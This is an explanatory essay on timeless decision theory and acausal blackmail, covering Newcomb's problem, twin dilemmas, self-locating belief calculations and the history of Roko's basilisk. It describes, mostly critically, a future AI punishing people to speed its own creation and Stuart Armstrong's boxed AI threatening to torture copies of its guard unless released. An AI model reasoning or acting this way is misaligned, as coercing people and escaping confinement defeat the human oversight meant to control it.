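# Acausal Blackmail and Acausal Democracy as Objections to Timeless Decision Theory

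## Timeless decision theory and choices that are linked without causation

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know everything about its situation. In most versions, the agent calculates the expected value of each available act by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products. It then chooses the act with the highest expected value. The versions differ in which probability they use. Under timeless decision theory, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), an agent chooses as though it determined the result of its reasoning wherever that same reasoning takes place, including places that no signal from the agent can reach.

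Critics have drawn two strange consequences from timeless decision theory. Both are called "acausal" because they involve choices that are related even though neither can affect the other. In acausal blackmail, a victim gives in to a threat from an agent it has never met and only infers to exist. Acausal democracy is a looser label for the idea that a person's choice is settled by something like a vote among people who reason alike, or among the people that person might have been. Both objections rely on ideas that grew out of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes.

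### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in 1969. A superintelligent being, the Predictor, sets two boxes before a player. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only box B ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Before making the offer, the Predictor forecast the choice, putting the million in box B if it expected one-boxing and leaving the box empty if it expected two-boxing. It has since moved on to another game, so the contents can no longer change. In Yudkowsky's telling, the player has watched a thousand earlier games, and the Predictor was right every time.

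Causal decision theory is the rule that you should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Its followers take both boxes. Let p be the probability that box B is full. Nothing the player does now can change p, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. Evidential decision theory is the rule that you should choose the act you would be happiest to learn you had chosen. Its followers normally take one box, because people who one-box turn out to be millionaires and it would be good news to learn you were one of them.

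The Predictor need not be anywhere near perfect for the evidential sum to favour one box. Let r be its accuracy, and suppose that it is equally accurate about players who take one box and players who take both. A one-boxer finds the million with probability r. A two-boxer gets only $1,000 with probability r, and $1,001,000 when the Predictor slips up. The expected values are:

- one-boxing: 1,000,000r
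- two-boxing: 1,000r + 1,001,000(1 − r) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000r

One-boxing is worth more when 2,000,000r > 1,001,000, that is, when r exceeds 50.05%.

| Accuracy r | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 60% | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The assumption of equal accuracy is necessary here. Suppose that 60% of people take one box and that the Predictor fills box B for everybody. It is right 60% of the time, well above the threshold, yet a player who takes both boxes gets $1,001,000. So a high overall success rate is not enough, and the prediction also has to vary with the individual player's choice.

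Evidential reasoning also has a problem case. In Yudkowsky's version, 89% of people with a certain gene die of throat abscesses if they chew gum, and 99% if they don't. Among people without the gene, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing gum lowers the risk in both groups, but the gene also makes people more likely to chew it, so gum-chewers as a group die far more often. A simple evidential reasoner therefore avoids gum, because learning that she chews it would be bad news. Some evidential theorists reply that a person who has already noticed her craving learns nothing more by giving in to it. But by its proponents' own account, the same reply leads to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky wanted a single rule under which an agent takes one box and chews gum.

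### How the timeless theory works

He starts from two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune. Each is about to multiply 678 by 987 and show the result, at moments so close together that no light signal could pass between them. An observer has inspected both machines down to the transistors and knows that they work. She has not done the multiplication and knows only that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, so she gives each a probability of one half. She should also give a probability of one half to both screens showing 669,186, rather than the quarter she would give if the displays were independent.

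An ordinary causal graph, which draws each uncertain quantity as a node and each direct influence as an arrow, gives the wrong probability. Once the observer knows the full physical state of both machines, no physical common cause remains that could make the two unknown results match, so the graph treats them as independent. Yudkowsky adds a node for the result of the multiplication itself, with an arrow to each display. He denies that this commits him to abstract objects that act on the physical world. The node represents the observer's ignorance of a mathematical fact, and he keeps it because the graph then yields sensible probabilities.

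The next step is to treat a decision in the same way. Andy is a person whose mind runs on a computer, so he can be copied. At 7 a.m. the Predictor makes a copy, runs it through the choice between the boxes, and fills box B only if the copy takes box B alone. At 8 a.m. the original Andy chooses. The copy and the original are two instances, or separate runs, of the same computation. In the graph, a single node represents the output of that computation. Arrows lead from this node to Andy's choice and to the copy's choice, and another arrow leads from the copy's choice to the contents of box B.

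Andy compares his options by setting the output node to each value in turn. If the output is "one box", the copy took one box, box B is full, and Andy gets $1,000,000. If the output is "both", the copy took both, box B is empty, and Andy gets $1,000. The first total is higher, so the computation returns "one box" at both 7 a.m. and 8 a.m. Andy's act at 8 a.m. has no effect on the box, just as the screen in Mongolia has no effect on the screen on Neptune.

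Altair (2023), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, presents the three theories as one formula applied to three treatments of the graph. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where do(X = x) means cutting every arrow that leads into node X and setting X to x by hand, the expected value of an option a is:

- evidential: Σ U(o) · P(o | act = a)
- causal: Σ U(o) · P(o | do(act = a))
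- timeless: Σ U(o) · P(o | do(output = a))

U(o) is the value of outcome o, and the sum runs over all outcomes. An evidential agent does not change the graph. A causal agent cuts the arrows into its own physical act, which disconnects that act from its copy's. A timeless agent cuts the arrows into the output node instead, so the arrows from that node to the instances remain. It therefore treats the gum case differently from the boxes, because no arrow leads from the output of a person's reasoning to her genes. Setting the output to "chew" does not change the probability of carrying the gene, so a timeless agent chews.

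In a forum post, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky summarised the rule in a sentence that begins "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". He also listed what was missing, including how to handle computations that correlate only uncertainly and computations that reason about one another without running a full simulation. These gaps make the theory hard to apply outside stories about exact copies. The 2010 paper has a stopgap. The Predictor might simulate Andy in rooms with walls of various colours and find that 999 of every 1,000 simulated Andys take one box. Since wall colour is irrelevant to the choice, the Predictor can be confident about the real Andy too. Yudkowsky represents this by an arrow from Andy's output to the forecast, with a probability attached, which is enough to reproduce the calculations with r above.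 He calls the reasoning behind the arrow somewhat ad hoc, and it gives no general test for when two different minds are similar enough for their choices to be treated as linked.

Another difficulty is that a deterministic computation has only one output. When Andy considers the alternatives, all but one of the situations he imagines are therefore logically impossible, just as it is impossible for 678 times 987 to have a different product. Yudkowsky accepts this. He holds that an agent should not weigh situations it already knows to be impossible, and he argues that causal decision theorists do so when they imagine a world where the copy takes both boxes and the original takes one. But how to reason about what would follow if a mathematical fact were different remains an open question. In *Functional Decision Theory*, a later statement of the approach, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) say that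 the lack of a satisfactory account is the theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory.

### A Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

The Prisoner's Dilemma, an old problem from game theory, does not need the Predictor, which can seem contrived. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent and her psychological twin play once, in separate rooms, and cannot communicate. Both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator receives nothing.

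Let q be the probability that the twin cooperates. For a causal agent, cooperating is worth $1,000,000 × q and defecting is worth $1,000 more, so she defects. Her twin does too, and each gets $1,000. The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the twin in place of the box, and the philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure.

A timeless agent considers what would happen for each possible output of the reasoning she shares with her twin. If the output is "cooperate", both cooperate and she gets $1,000,000. If it is "defect", both defect and she gets $1,000. She rules out defecting while the twin cooperates, because the same computation would have to give two different answers. She therefore cooperates out of self-interest alone. She would defect against an opponent who defects no matter what.

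Few real opponents are exact copies. Suppose that the other player matches the agent's choice with probability r, whichever choice she makes. Altair labels the payoffs u₄ for defecting alone, u₃ for joint cooperation, u₂ for joint defection and u₁ for cooperating alone, with u₄ > u₃ > u₂ > u₁. Comparing the two expected values, cooperation wins when

r > (u₄ − u₁) / [(u₄ − u₁) + (u₃ − u₂)]

With the dollar amounts above, the threshold is again 50.05%. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, it rises to 75%. A weak correlation can therefore justify cooperation when the joint gain is very large, but even a fairly strong one may not be enough when the gain is modest. The same trade-off applies to correlated voting.

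### Updateless and functional decision theory

Much of the later argument concerns two successors to timeless decision theory. Wei Dai proposed the first, updateless decision theory, in 2009, before Yudkowsky's own theory had appeared as a paper. An updateless agent follows the policy that looks best before it takes its observations into account, where a policy fixes what the agent does in each situation it might face. It keeps to that policy even once it knows that doing so will lose it money, as in the coin-toss problem called counterfactual mugging. A timeless agent instead learns from what it sees and then looks for the best output. A comment under the forum post *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* describes the set of possible worlds as staying the same while evidence comes in. The second successor is Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory, in which an agent treats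 its choice as the output of a mathematical function and considers which output would be best. In the form they prefer, the theory also selects policies. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) separates the question of whether a theory is evidential, causal or functional from the question of whether it updates. The original timeless theory is roughly a functional theory that updates. An updateless causal agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem but still defects against its twin, because its policy can cause the Predictor's forecast but not the twin's policy.

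### Possible worlds and acausal trade

A possible world is a way things could be, with every fact settled. Decision theorists mostly use possible worlds to calculate the expected value of an act. The agent considers the worlds it cannot rule out, gives each a weight, works out how the act would turn out in each, and adds up the weighted results. Suppose an act gains 10 units in worlds with a combined weight of 0.1 and loses 2 units in the rest, which have a combined weight of 0.9. Its expected value is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, so the agent should not do it. An agent that considered only the worlds where the act gains 10 units would have done it.

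For this purpose only one of the worlds has to exist. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the scenarios an agent imagines to notes on scratch paper. But some writers in the debate hold that many or all possible worlds exist. One basis for this is modal realism, Lewis's view that every possible world is as real as ours, which he defended because it gave a unified account of what makes claims about possibility and necessity true. Another is many-worlds quantum mechanics, which goes back to the physicist Hugh Everett. On this view, when a measurement could have several results, each occurs in some branch of reality. Supporters take the equations at face value and don't add a rule that eliminates every branch but one. The cosmologist Max Tegmark proposes a larger ensemble, in which every mathematical structure exists physically and our universe is one of them. That would remove the question of why these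 laws hold and no others. Writers on updateless decision theory often have Tegmark's ensemble in mind.

If the other worlds are real, a world's weight cannot simply be the chance that it is the one that exists. Some interpret the weight as the probability that the agent is in that world, others as how much the agent cares about what happens there. The calculations look the same under both interpretations, but disputes about the weights differ, because evidence can correct a probability, while it is much less clear what could correct a degree of caring.

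There might also be agents to deal with in real worlds beyond our reach, or in the far regions of a large enough universe. Acausal trade is an exchange in which each of two agents out of contact does what the other wants because it predicts that the other will do the same. Suppose one agent wants more poetry and the other wants more mathematics. Each can produce what the other wants, which leaves the producer 1 unit worse off and the other 3 units better off. If both produce, each gains 2 units overall. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and by the formula above each should produce when it puts the chance of a matching choice above two thirds. The agents need not be copies, but each must know the other well enough to predict it and must care about poems or proofs it will never see. If the agents threaten harm instead of offering favours, the trade becomes the blackmail scenario.

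### Two kinds of objection

Critics can attack a decision theory by showing that it recommends a bad act. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the player can see a million dollars in box B and a thousand in box A, yet functional decision theory recommends taking only box B. A critic would say she is throwing away a thousand dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a player disposed to take both boxes would almost never find box B full.

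A commenter under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* proposed a different case, in which people submit programs to play a Prisoner's Dilemma. The timeless programs already in the game assign equal probability to meeting a timeless program and a causal one. On those odds, cooperating has an expected score of 2.5 points and defecting has an expected score of 1, so they cooperate. A causal program entered against them defects and scores 6, while a timeless one would have scored 5. Yudkowsky replied that the example falls outside the class of problems for which he claimed success, because the other programs respond to how a player decides and not only to what it decides. He granted that it was still an interesting dilemma.

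Without disputing the theory's advice in such cases, one can object that its believers may assume links too readily. Newcomb's problem stipulates a link between the player's choice and the forecast, but an agent needs a reason to think that a mind in another universe, or a stranger in the next polling booth, is running the same reasoning. The winnings in Newcomb's problem don't provide that reason. A false belief about links does not by itself refute the theory, just as a false belief about the weather does not refute causal decision theory. It counts against the theory only if the theory encourages it, for instance by leading an agent to identify itself with a whole class of computations when it is only one member.

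In September 2010 a commenter on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, attacked both acausal exchange and the theory's account of voting together. The blackmail scenario can be used to object either that the theory recommends a payment no sound theory should recommend, or that it relies on a chain of inferences about a blackmailer whom the victim has no good reason to believe in.

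## How blackmail by a distant simulator is supposed to work

A commenter illustrated the reasoning with a story under the LessWrong post *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, which discusses how to protect an AI from manipulation by minds it will never meet. TOM is an AI that people have built on Earth. Elsewhere in the multiverse, a superintelligence called EGBERT has decided, for reasons of its own, to run a trillion simulations of TOM. No signal can pass between them, but TOM works out, or comes to suspect, that EGBERT and its simulations exist. The simulated TOMs would outnumber the one on Earth by a trillion to one, so TOM concludes that it is probably a simulation and therefore at EGBERT's mercy. This belief is supposed to give EGBERT influence over what TOM does on Earth.

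The commenter, writing more than fourteen years after the idea first became notorious, told the story in order to attack it. In general form the argument runs as follows:

1. A distant agent exists, and you can exchange no signals with it.
2. It runs exact simulations of you, with the same thoughts and experiences as yours.
3. It will harm the copies that do not do what it wants.
4. You cannot tell whether you are the original or one of the copies.
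5. You and the copies carry out the same computation, so you all make the same choice.

Therefore you should do what the agent wants. This conclusion also requires the harm, weighted by its probability, to be worse than what you would lose by complying.

### Where the premises come from

Timeless decision theory supplies only the premise that you and your copies make the same choice. The belief that the blackmailer exists comes from metaphysics or cosmology. Someone who accepts modal realism already believes that every possible blackmailer is real, including those who make the opposite demand, which complicates the argument. Anyone else would assign the blackmailer's existence some small probability.

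The claim about exact simulations assumes that a computer could reproduce everything you think and feel. Yudkowsky could stipulate this for Andy, whose mind ran on a computer to begin with, but for a human being it is a substantial assumption. The agent must also have come to simulate you in particular without ever having observed you.

Your uncertainty about which instance you are falls under the theory of self-locating belief, which is about how to divide your confidence among the places in the world where you might be. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses similar reasoning in his simulation argument. He argues that if simulated people with experiences like ours greatly outnumber unsimulated ones, we should think we are probably simulated. You can accept this reasoning without holding any view about Newcomb's problem.

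The threat of harm depends on the blackmailer's motives. EGBERT presumably wants something to happen on Earth, but neither a copy's actions inside a simulation nor punishing the copy would bring it about. If EGBERT followed causal decision theory, it would therefore see no reason to spend resources on punishment. If it followed timeless decision theory, it might regard its policy on punishment as linked to TOM's expectations about that policy, and so find a reason to carry out the threat. The argument therefore uses the timeless theory a second time, to explain why the blackmailer would punish the copy.

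The blackmail can work on a victim who fears only for herself even if she follows causal decision theory. Suppose she gives a probability of one half to being a simulated copy. If she is one, refusing will cause her own punishment in the ordinary sense of "cause", so she should take that risk into account under causal decision theory. She would give in for the same reason that she would hand her money to a mugger who might have a gun.

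The shared choice matters when the victim is sure she is the original and cares what happens to the copies. On causal reasoning, she can't affect their choices, so paying would achieve nothing, but on timeless reasoning, if she refuses, they all refuse and suffer for it. So the scenario counts against timeless decision theory in particular only if the victim pays for the copies' sake or the theory gives the blackmailer its motive. If she pays out of self-interest because she might be a copy, the scenario is as much a problem for causal decision theory.

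### How the copies change the calculation

TOM's figure of a trillion simulations to one original assumes that EGBERT exists. If EGBERT doesn't exist, there is only one TOM, and it is on Earth. To conclude that it is probably a copy, TOM has to decide how likely EGBERT is to exist, and whether the number of copies should affect that estimate.

Suppose that you lose 10 units of utility by complying and that a punished copy loses 1,000. If the blackmailer exists, it runs 999,999 copies of you, so there are a million instances including the original. Your prior credence in the blackmailer, before you take the number of copies into account, is one in a million. This is your credence that the agent exists, simulates you exactly, makes this particular demand and punishes refusal. The figure is only illustrative, but it isn't absurdly low for a claim with so many parts, since four independent conditions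 with a probability of 3% each have a joint probability of less than one in a million.

On one view, you keep your credence that the blackmailer exists at one in a million, despite the copies, and divide it equally among the million instances of you that would exist. The probability that you are a copy is then 0.000001 × 999,999/1,000,000, which is still almost exactly one in a million. You should refuse, because the expected loss from refusing is about 0.001 and the loss from complying is ten thousand times as large.

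On the other view, every instance counts equally. The possibility that the blackmailer exists has a weight of one in a million and contains a million instances, for a total of 1. The possibility that it does not exist has a weight of almost 1 and contains one instance, for a total of almost 1. The totals are nearly equal, so the probability that you are a copy is about one half. The expected loss from refusing is then about 500, so you should pay the 10.

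For a prior credence c and a number of copies N, the probability that you are a copy is:

- if copies do not raise the credence: cN / (N + 1)
- if every instance counts equally: cN / (1 + cN)

In the first formula, N almost cancels out once it is large. Complying is then worthwhile only if c itself exceeds about 1%, the ratio of the cost to the threatened loss. In the second formula only the product cN matters, so a blackmailer that is a thousand times less credible can make up for it with a thousand times as many copies. With c at one in a million, the expected cost of refusing is:

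| Number of copies | If copies do not raise the credence | If every instance counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| 999 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 10,101 | 0.001 | 10 |
| 999,999 | 0.001 | 500 |
| 1 trillion | 0.001 | just under 1,000 |

Philosophers have argued over the same two rules in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice, and between the wakings they give her a drug that makes her forget the first. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed tails? Some answer one half, because she already knew she would wake and so has learned nothing new. Others answer two thirds, because tails leads to twice as many wakings as heads.

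The case for counting every waking equally is that if the experiment is run many times, two thirds of the wakings follow tails, and someone who bets at every waking will do best by using those odds. But the same rule makes a hypothesis more credible just because it has more people like you in it. Bostrom imagines a philosopher who tells physicists that they need not test two rival cosmologies, because one of them predicts a trillion times more observers and is therefore almost certainly true. Few people find this acceptable, and a blackmail story that becomes more believable as the number of copies grows has the same defect. The rival rule also leads to odd results, such as the doomsday argument, on which our early position in human history is evidence that the history will be short. There is no agreement on which rule is right, and the blackmail argument can't get from such a low prior credence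 to its conclusion without the first.

An agent can try to avoid the question of which instance she is by comparing the possible outputs of her reasoning, as in the example of Andy. She then has to decide how much to care about each instance, and this choice reproduces the difference between the two rules. If she adds up the losses of all instances, the expected loss from refusing is 0.000001 × 999,999 × 1,000, or about 1,000. Complying means a loss of 10 per instance, and the expected number of instances is about two, so the expected loss is about 20. The ratio is 50 to 1, the same as 500 to 10. If she looks instead at the average loss per instance, the expected loss is 0.001 from refusing and 10 from complying, the same as when the copies don't affect her credence. If she cares only about the original, whom the blackmailer cannot harm, she loses nothing by refusing.

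All of these calculations assume that the blackmailer would make the same 999,999 copies, and punish them for refusing, whatever your policy was. If it copied only people it expected to give in, a policy of refusing would change the number of copies, and the comparison would have a different result.

### Ordinary blackmail, Pascal's mugging and messages from a simulator

An ordinary blackmailer tells his victim what he wants and what he will do if he doesn't get it. He learns whether she has paid, and her payment causes him to hold back. In acausal blackmail, the original victim receives no message, and her compliance does not cause the blackmailer to hold back. She has to infer both the threat and the demand, and the blackmailer has to rely on its simulations to know how she will respond. A kidnapper who carries out a threat may also hope that the next family will hear of it and pay sooner,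 but a distant simulator cannot spread the news to the world where the original lives.

Pascal's mugging also involves a tiny probability and an enormous number. A stranger demands five dollars and says he will otherwise use powers from outside our universe to kill an unimaginably large number of people. Writing a vastly larger number takes only a few more symbols, so the threatened loss can grow much faster than the stranger's claim loses credibility. An agent who just multiplies the probability by the loss will hand over the money. The case differs from blackmail by a distant simulator in that the stranger tells the victim his threat, the people in danger are other people, and the victim's choice need not be linked with anybody else's.

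The mugging depends entirely on the size of the stakes, so one common reply is to put an upper limit on how bad any outcome can be. This reply doesn't help the self-interested victim of a distant simulator, because she has only 1,000 to lose. Her expected loss from refusing stays below that figure however many copies there are. The extra copies strengthen the threat by making her more confident that she is one of them. An agent who adds up the losses of all the copies faces something much more like the mugging, because her total has no upper limit.

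A simulated person might also receive instructions from whoever runs the simulation. In the thread about TOM, another commenter suggested that TOM could learn what EGBERT wanted from its hints. The story's author replied that this would be a different scenario. Nothing from EGBERT can reach TOM on Earth, and an exact copy has the same experiences as the original, so neither can receive hints. If TOM did receive a genuine message from EGBERT, it would know that it was in a simulation and that the simulator had power over it. It would face ordinary coercion, and no original elsewhere would be making the same choice for the same reasons.

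That answer depends on the original being out of reach. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Stuart Armstrong, an AI locked in a box tells its guard that it will create several million perfect copies of him, all in his present situation, and torture them unless he lets it out. The guard cannot tell from the message whether he is the original, because the AI can show the same words to the copies. He also knows what the AI wants and has reason to think that it exists. A distant blackmailer lacks these advantages.

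### Roko's post

A user called Roko made the idea notorious with a post on LessWrong in July 2010. LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk*, a page in the site's wiki, reproduces passages from the post and from Yudkowsky's replies. (A basilisk is a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, and the name suggests that merely hearing the argument is dangerous.)

Roko was criticising Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligent AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought further. Such an AI would do a great deal of good, so it would want to exist as soon as possible. Roko argued that it might therefore have committed itself to punishing people who knew about threats to human survival and had not given all their disposable income to reducing them. The prospect of punishment would make people give more. *Roko's basilisk may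 work on humans*, a later post, describes the aim as getting the AI built earlier and in more worlds, at the expense of a few victims. Roko called the punishment unjust but thought it was exactly the kind of injustice a utilitarian would commit. He wrote that the AI "might" do this, and addressed part of the argument to readers who thought the probability was only 1%.

A reconstruction of the reasoning on LessWrong uses two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice lives first and has read the program that Bob will run. The program makes Bob do things she likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she hasn't. Alice therefore knows about the threat in advance, and if she is certain that Bob will exist, she seems to have a reason to pay. If the program followed causal decision theory, she would see that Bob wouldn't waste resources rewarding or punishing a decision she had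 already made. But if Bob follows timeless or updateless decision theory, he can treat his choice as correlated with hers, because she has in effect been running a copy of him in her head.

Roko's AI differs from EGBERT. It would arise later in our own world, where people alive today could help to cause it. Those who lived long enough to meet it could be punished in person, so the threat does not depend on their wondering whether they are copies. Another difference is that in the story of Alice and Bob the victim models the blackmailer, whereas EGBERT, the blackmailer, models TOM. Yudkowsky's reply widened the subject to distant blackmailers in general.

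That reply was furious and partly in capital letters. Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot and wrote that people should not think about blackmailing superintelligences in enough detail to give them a motive for carrying out their threats. He deleted the post and the discussion beneath it, saying he did not want it to give people nightmares or give distant superintelligences a reason to follow through. He added that he doubted whether anyone foolish enough to try knew the necessary detail, and wasn't sure he knew it himself. He then banned the topic from the site, and the ban lasted several years.

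In 2014 Yudkowsky wrote on Reddit that, so far as he knew, the basilisk did not work and had harmed nobody. He thought nobody, himself included, knew enough about a future AI to become a victim even on purpose. It had seemed obvious to him that an AI with humanity's extrapolated values would never torture people for hearing an idea, so it had not occurred to him that Roko was right. He had deleted Roko's post because he was afraid that "some unknown variant" of the idea might be a real hazard, and because nobody would benefit from reading it. He called his shouting very foolish.

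This later account fits his 2010 comment reasonably well. There he already doubted that anyone could meet the conditions for being blackmailed, which is evidence against the story that he believed Roko's argument as it stood. But he also wrote that Roko had potentially given superintelligences an increased motive to do extremely evil things. So he acted because he thought some version of the danger was possible, and not only to spare the feelings of anxious readers.

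### What later accounts got wrong

Roko took it for granted that being punished by a future AI for failing to help create it would be terrible, and he concluded that nobody should build an AI that would do this. Many people know the argument instead as an appeal for money, in which a future AI will torture anyone who fails to help build it, so everyone should help. RationalWiki, a site that collects criticism of fringe ideas, called it a futurist version of Pascal's wager that people used to win support or donations. Its article *Roko's basilisk* presents the conclusion as the claim that an all-powerful AI might retroactively punish those who did not help to create it, which for Roko was an intermediate step. When a commenter objected that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the gates of the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organisation, Roko agreed and said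 that he was on the side of the mob. He wanted the institute to replace its proposal with one that could not punish people who worked to reduce the risks.

According to LessWrong, commenters broadly rejected the argument at the time, mostly because an AI that already existed would gain nothing by punishing people for their past decisions. The site has an interest in saying so, but critics who repeat the common belief that members accepted the argument and lived in fear of it have relied almost entirely on the ban as evidence, and the ban shows only what one moderator thought. It also kept members from explaining their views, so for years RationalWiki was the main source on the affair. By 2014, when a webcomic mentioned the basilisk, users in the LessWrong thread *xkcd on the AI box experiment* were mostly making jokes, proposing to sell plush basilisks and complaining about how Yudkowsky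 had handled things. That thread came four years later, though, and frightened people may not have joined in. Some members, like Yudkowsky, did think that somebody might find a way to repair the argument.

The number of people harmed has grown in the retelling. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a recent essay, repeats *Slate* magazine's statement that Roko had given several users nightmares and brought them to the point of breakdown. In the exchange that LessWrong reproduces, Roko himself reports that "one person at SIAI", the Singularity Institute, had nightmares and wished to remain anonymous. Yudkowsky quotes this sentence before replying, so a reader could mistake it for his own. The exchange is good evidence that the idea badly frightened at least one person, but it mentions no breakdowns.

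*Slate* also said in 2014 that the danger came from committing to timeless decision theory, since a blackmailer would see that the threat worked on people who reasoned that way. Of the popular claims, this one bears most directly on the theory. LessWrong replies that nobody has formally shown that agents following timeless decision theory or related theories give in to blackmail. In his angry 2010 comment, Yudkowsky had already said that one should accept every beneficial acausal trade and ignore every attempt at acausal blackmail, though he admitted that he could not yet prove it.

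## Whether a timeless agent would refuse to pay

The argument for paying takes the blackmailer's behaviour as given. In the calculations with a million copies, the distant agent made the copies and punished those who refused, whether or not the victim was someone who would pay. But an agent that can simulate you can also find out in advance whether you would pay. If you wouldn't, threatening you gains it nothing, and carrying out the threat wastes resources. Anyone who chooses a policy and expects blackmailers to predict it has a reason to refuse, because people who refuse will attract fewer threats.

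The strength of this reply depends on how many fewer threats refusers attract. Suppose, as before, that paying means a loss of 10 and punishment a loss of 1,000. For simplicity, suppose also that threats arrive openly and that a payer pays only when she receives one. Let a be the probability that someone with a policy of paying receives a threat, and b the probability for someone with a policy of refusing. Their expected losses are 10a and 1,000b, so refusing is better when b is less than a hundredth of a.

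Imagine a blackmailer that threatens only the people it predicts will pay, and that has the same accuracy r with payers and refusers. A payer receives a threat with probability r. A refuser receives one only by mistake, with probability 1 − r. Refusing is better when

1,000(1 − r) < 10r

that is, when r exceeds 1,000/1,010, or about 99.01%.

| Accuracy r | Expected loss from paying | Expected loss from refusing |
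|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.00 | 100.00 |
| 99% | 9.90 | 10.00 |
| 99.01% | 9.90 | 9.90 |
| 99.9% | 9.99 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 10.00 | 0 |

One-boxing in Newcomb's problem needed an accuracy of only 50.05%. Refusing to pay needs a much higher accuracy because a refuser who is threatened by mistake loses a hundred times as much as a payer. The required accuracy also rises with the punishment. If a refuser stood to lose 1,000,000, the blackmailer would have to be right more than 99.999% of the time for refusing to be the better policy. A blackmailer can therefore weaken the case for refusing by threatening something worse.

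If prediction is perfect but a fraction f of blackmailers threaten everyone and punish whoever refuses, a payer always loses 10. A refuser loses 1,000 only if she meets one of these indiscriminate blackmailers, so her expected loss is 1,000f. Refusing is therefore better only when f is below 1%. The requirements are stricter when prediction is also imperfect. If half a percent of blackmailers threaten everyone, the others need an accuracy of about 99.50% for refusing to be better.

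### Blackmail cases in functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to a case called mechanical blackmail, which comes from an earlier paper by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it online, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, she can't stop it. It stops only if the victim pays $1,000 within 24 hours. Since she doesn't want to incriminate herself, she runs the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and she predicts perfectly. The victim receives a letter telling him that the program is running.

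Followers of causal and evidential decision theory pay, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, which makes them good targets. Both would spend money beforehand on a way to bind themselves to refuse. A follower of functional decision theory doesn't need to bind herself. She considers what would happen under each possible output of her decision function for the case in which a letter arrives. If the output is "pay", the blackmailer runs the program and she loses $1,000. She refuses, because the blackmailer then foresees her refusal and leaves her alone.

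Even with the letter in her hand, a functional agent gives weight to worlds where it never came. A causal agent gives those worlds no weight once he adds the letter to his beliefs. The functional agent instead uses the letter to identify which output she is choosing, namely the one for "letter received". She then asks what the whole world would be like if that output were different. In most worlds where it is "refuse", the blackmailer never sent a letter.

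A timeless agent refuses only when refusing costs less on average than paying. If the blackmailer wrongly takes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so she refuses. The break-even error rate is 0.1%. (The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which she would pay, but refusing would then cost only $110, so this is probably a slip for 0.11%.) She also wouldn't want to switch to causal decision theory for a day after a letter came, because blackmailers write to people who switch.

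Another of their cases, XOR blackmail, counts against evidential decision theory. In logic, XOR means "exactly one of the two". A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. He sends the letter if there are no termites and she will pay, or if there are termites and she won't. Otherwise he sends nothing. He explains this rule in the letter.

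An evidential agent who receives the letter pays, because paying would prove that her house is sound. Suppose that 1% of houses have termites, and that homeowners can expect to lose $10,000 to them on average. Homeowners who would refuse to pay lose only that amount. Those who would pay lose another $990 on average, because they receive the letter whenever their house is sound. A causal agent refuses because paying can't affect the termites. A functional agent also refuses, because she recognises that her policy determines when she gets a letter, but not whether she has termites.

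*New paper* (2017), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), presents XOR blackmail as a case where evidential decision theory fails after succeeding in Newcomb's problem and the twin dilemma. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) argues that functional decision theory handles the counterexamples to both causal and evidential decision theory. XOR blackmail isn't really blackmail, since the predictor can't bring termites into the house. The case shows that a functional agent won't pay merely because paying would be good news. A distant simulator that punishes refusal presents a harder problem, because what happens to the simulated copies depends on the output of the victim's reasoning.

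### How far the original theory goes

Yudkowsky's original theory doesn't clearly give the same verdicts, because a timeless agent updates on what it sees. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the post that introduced updateless decision theory, describes an agent that treats an observation as an input and does not explicitly update on it. For each output it could return on that input, the agent estimates how the programs that make up the world would run, and it picks the output with the highest expected utility. When it evaluates a policy of refusing to pay, it therefore counts the full benefit of deterring blackmail letters.

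In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, by contrast, the agent works out what each output would lead to given what it already knows. If it knows that the blackmailer's program is running, it seems to lose $1,000,000 by refusing and $1,000 by paying, so it should pay.

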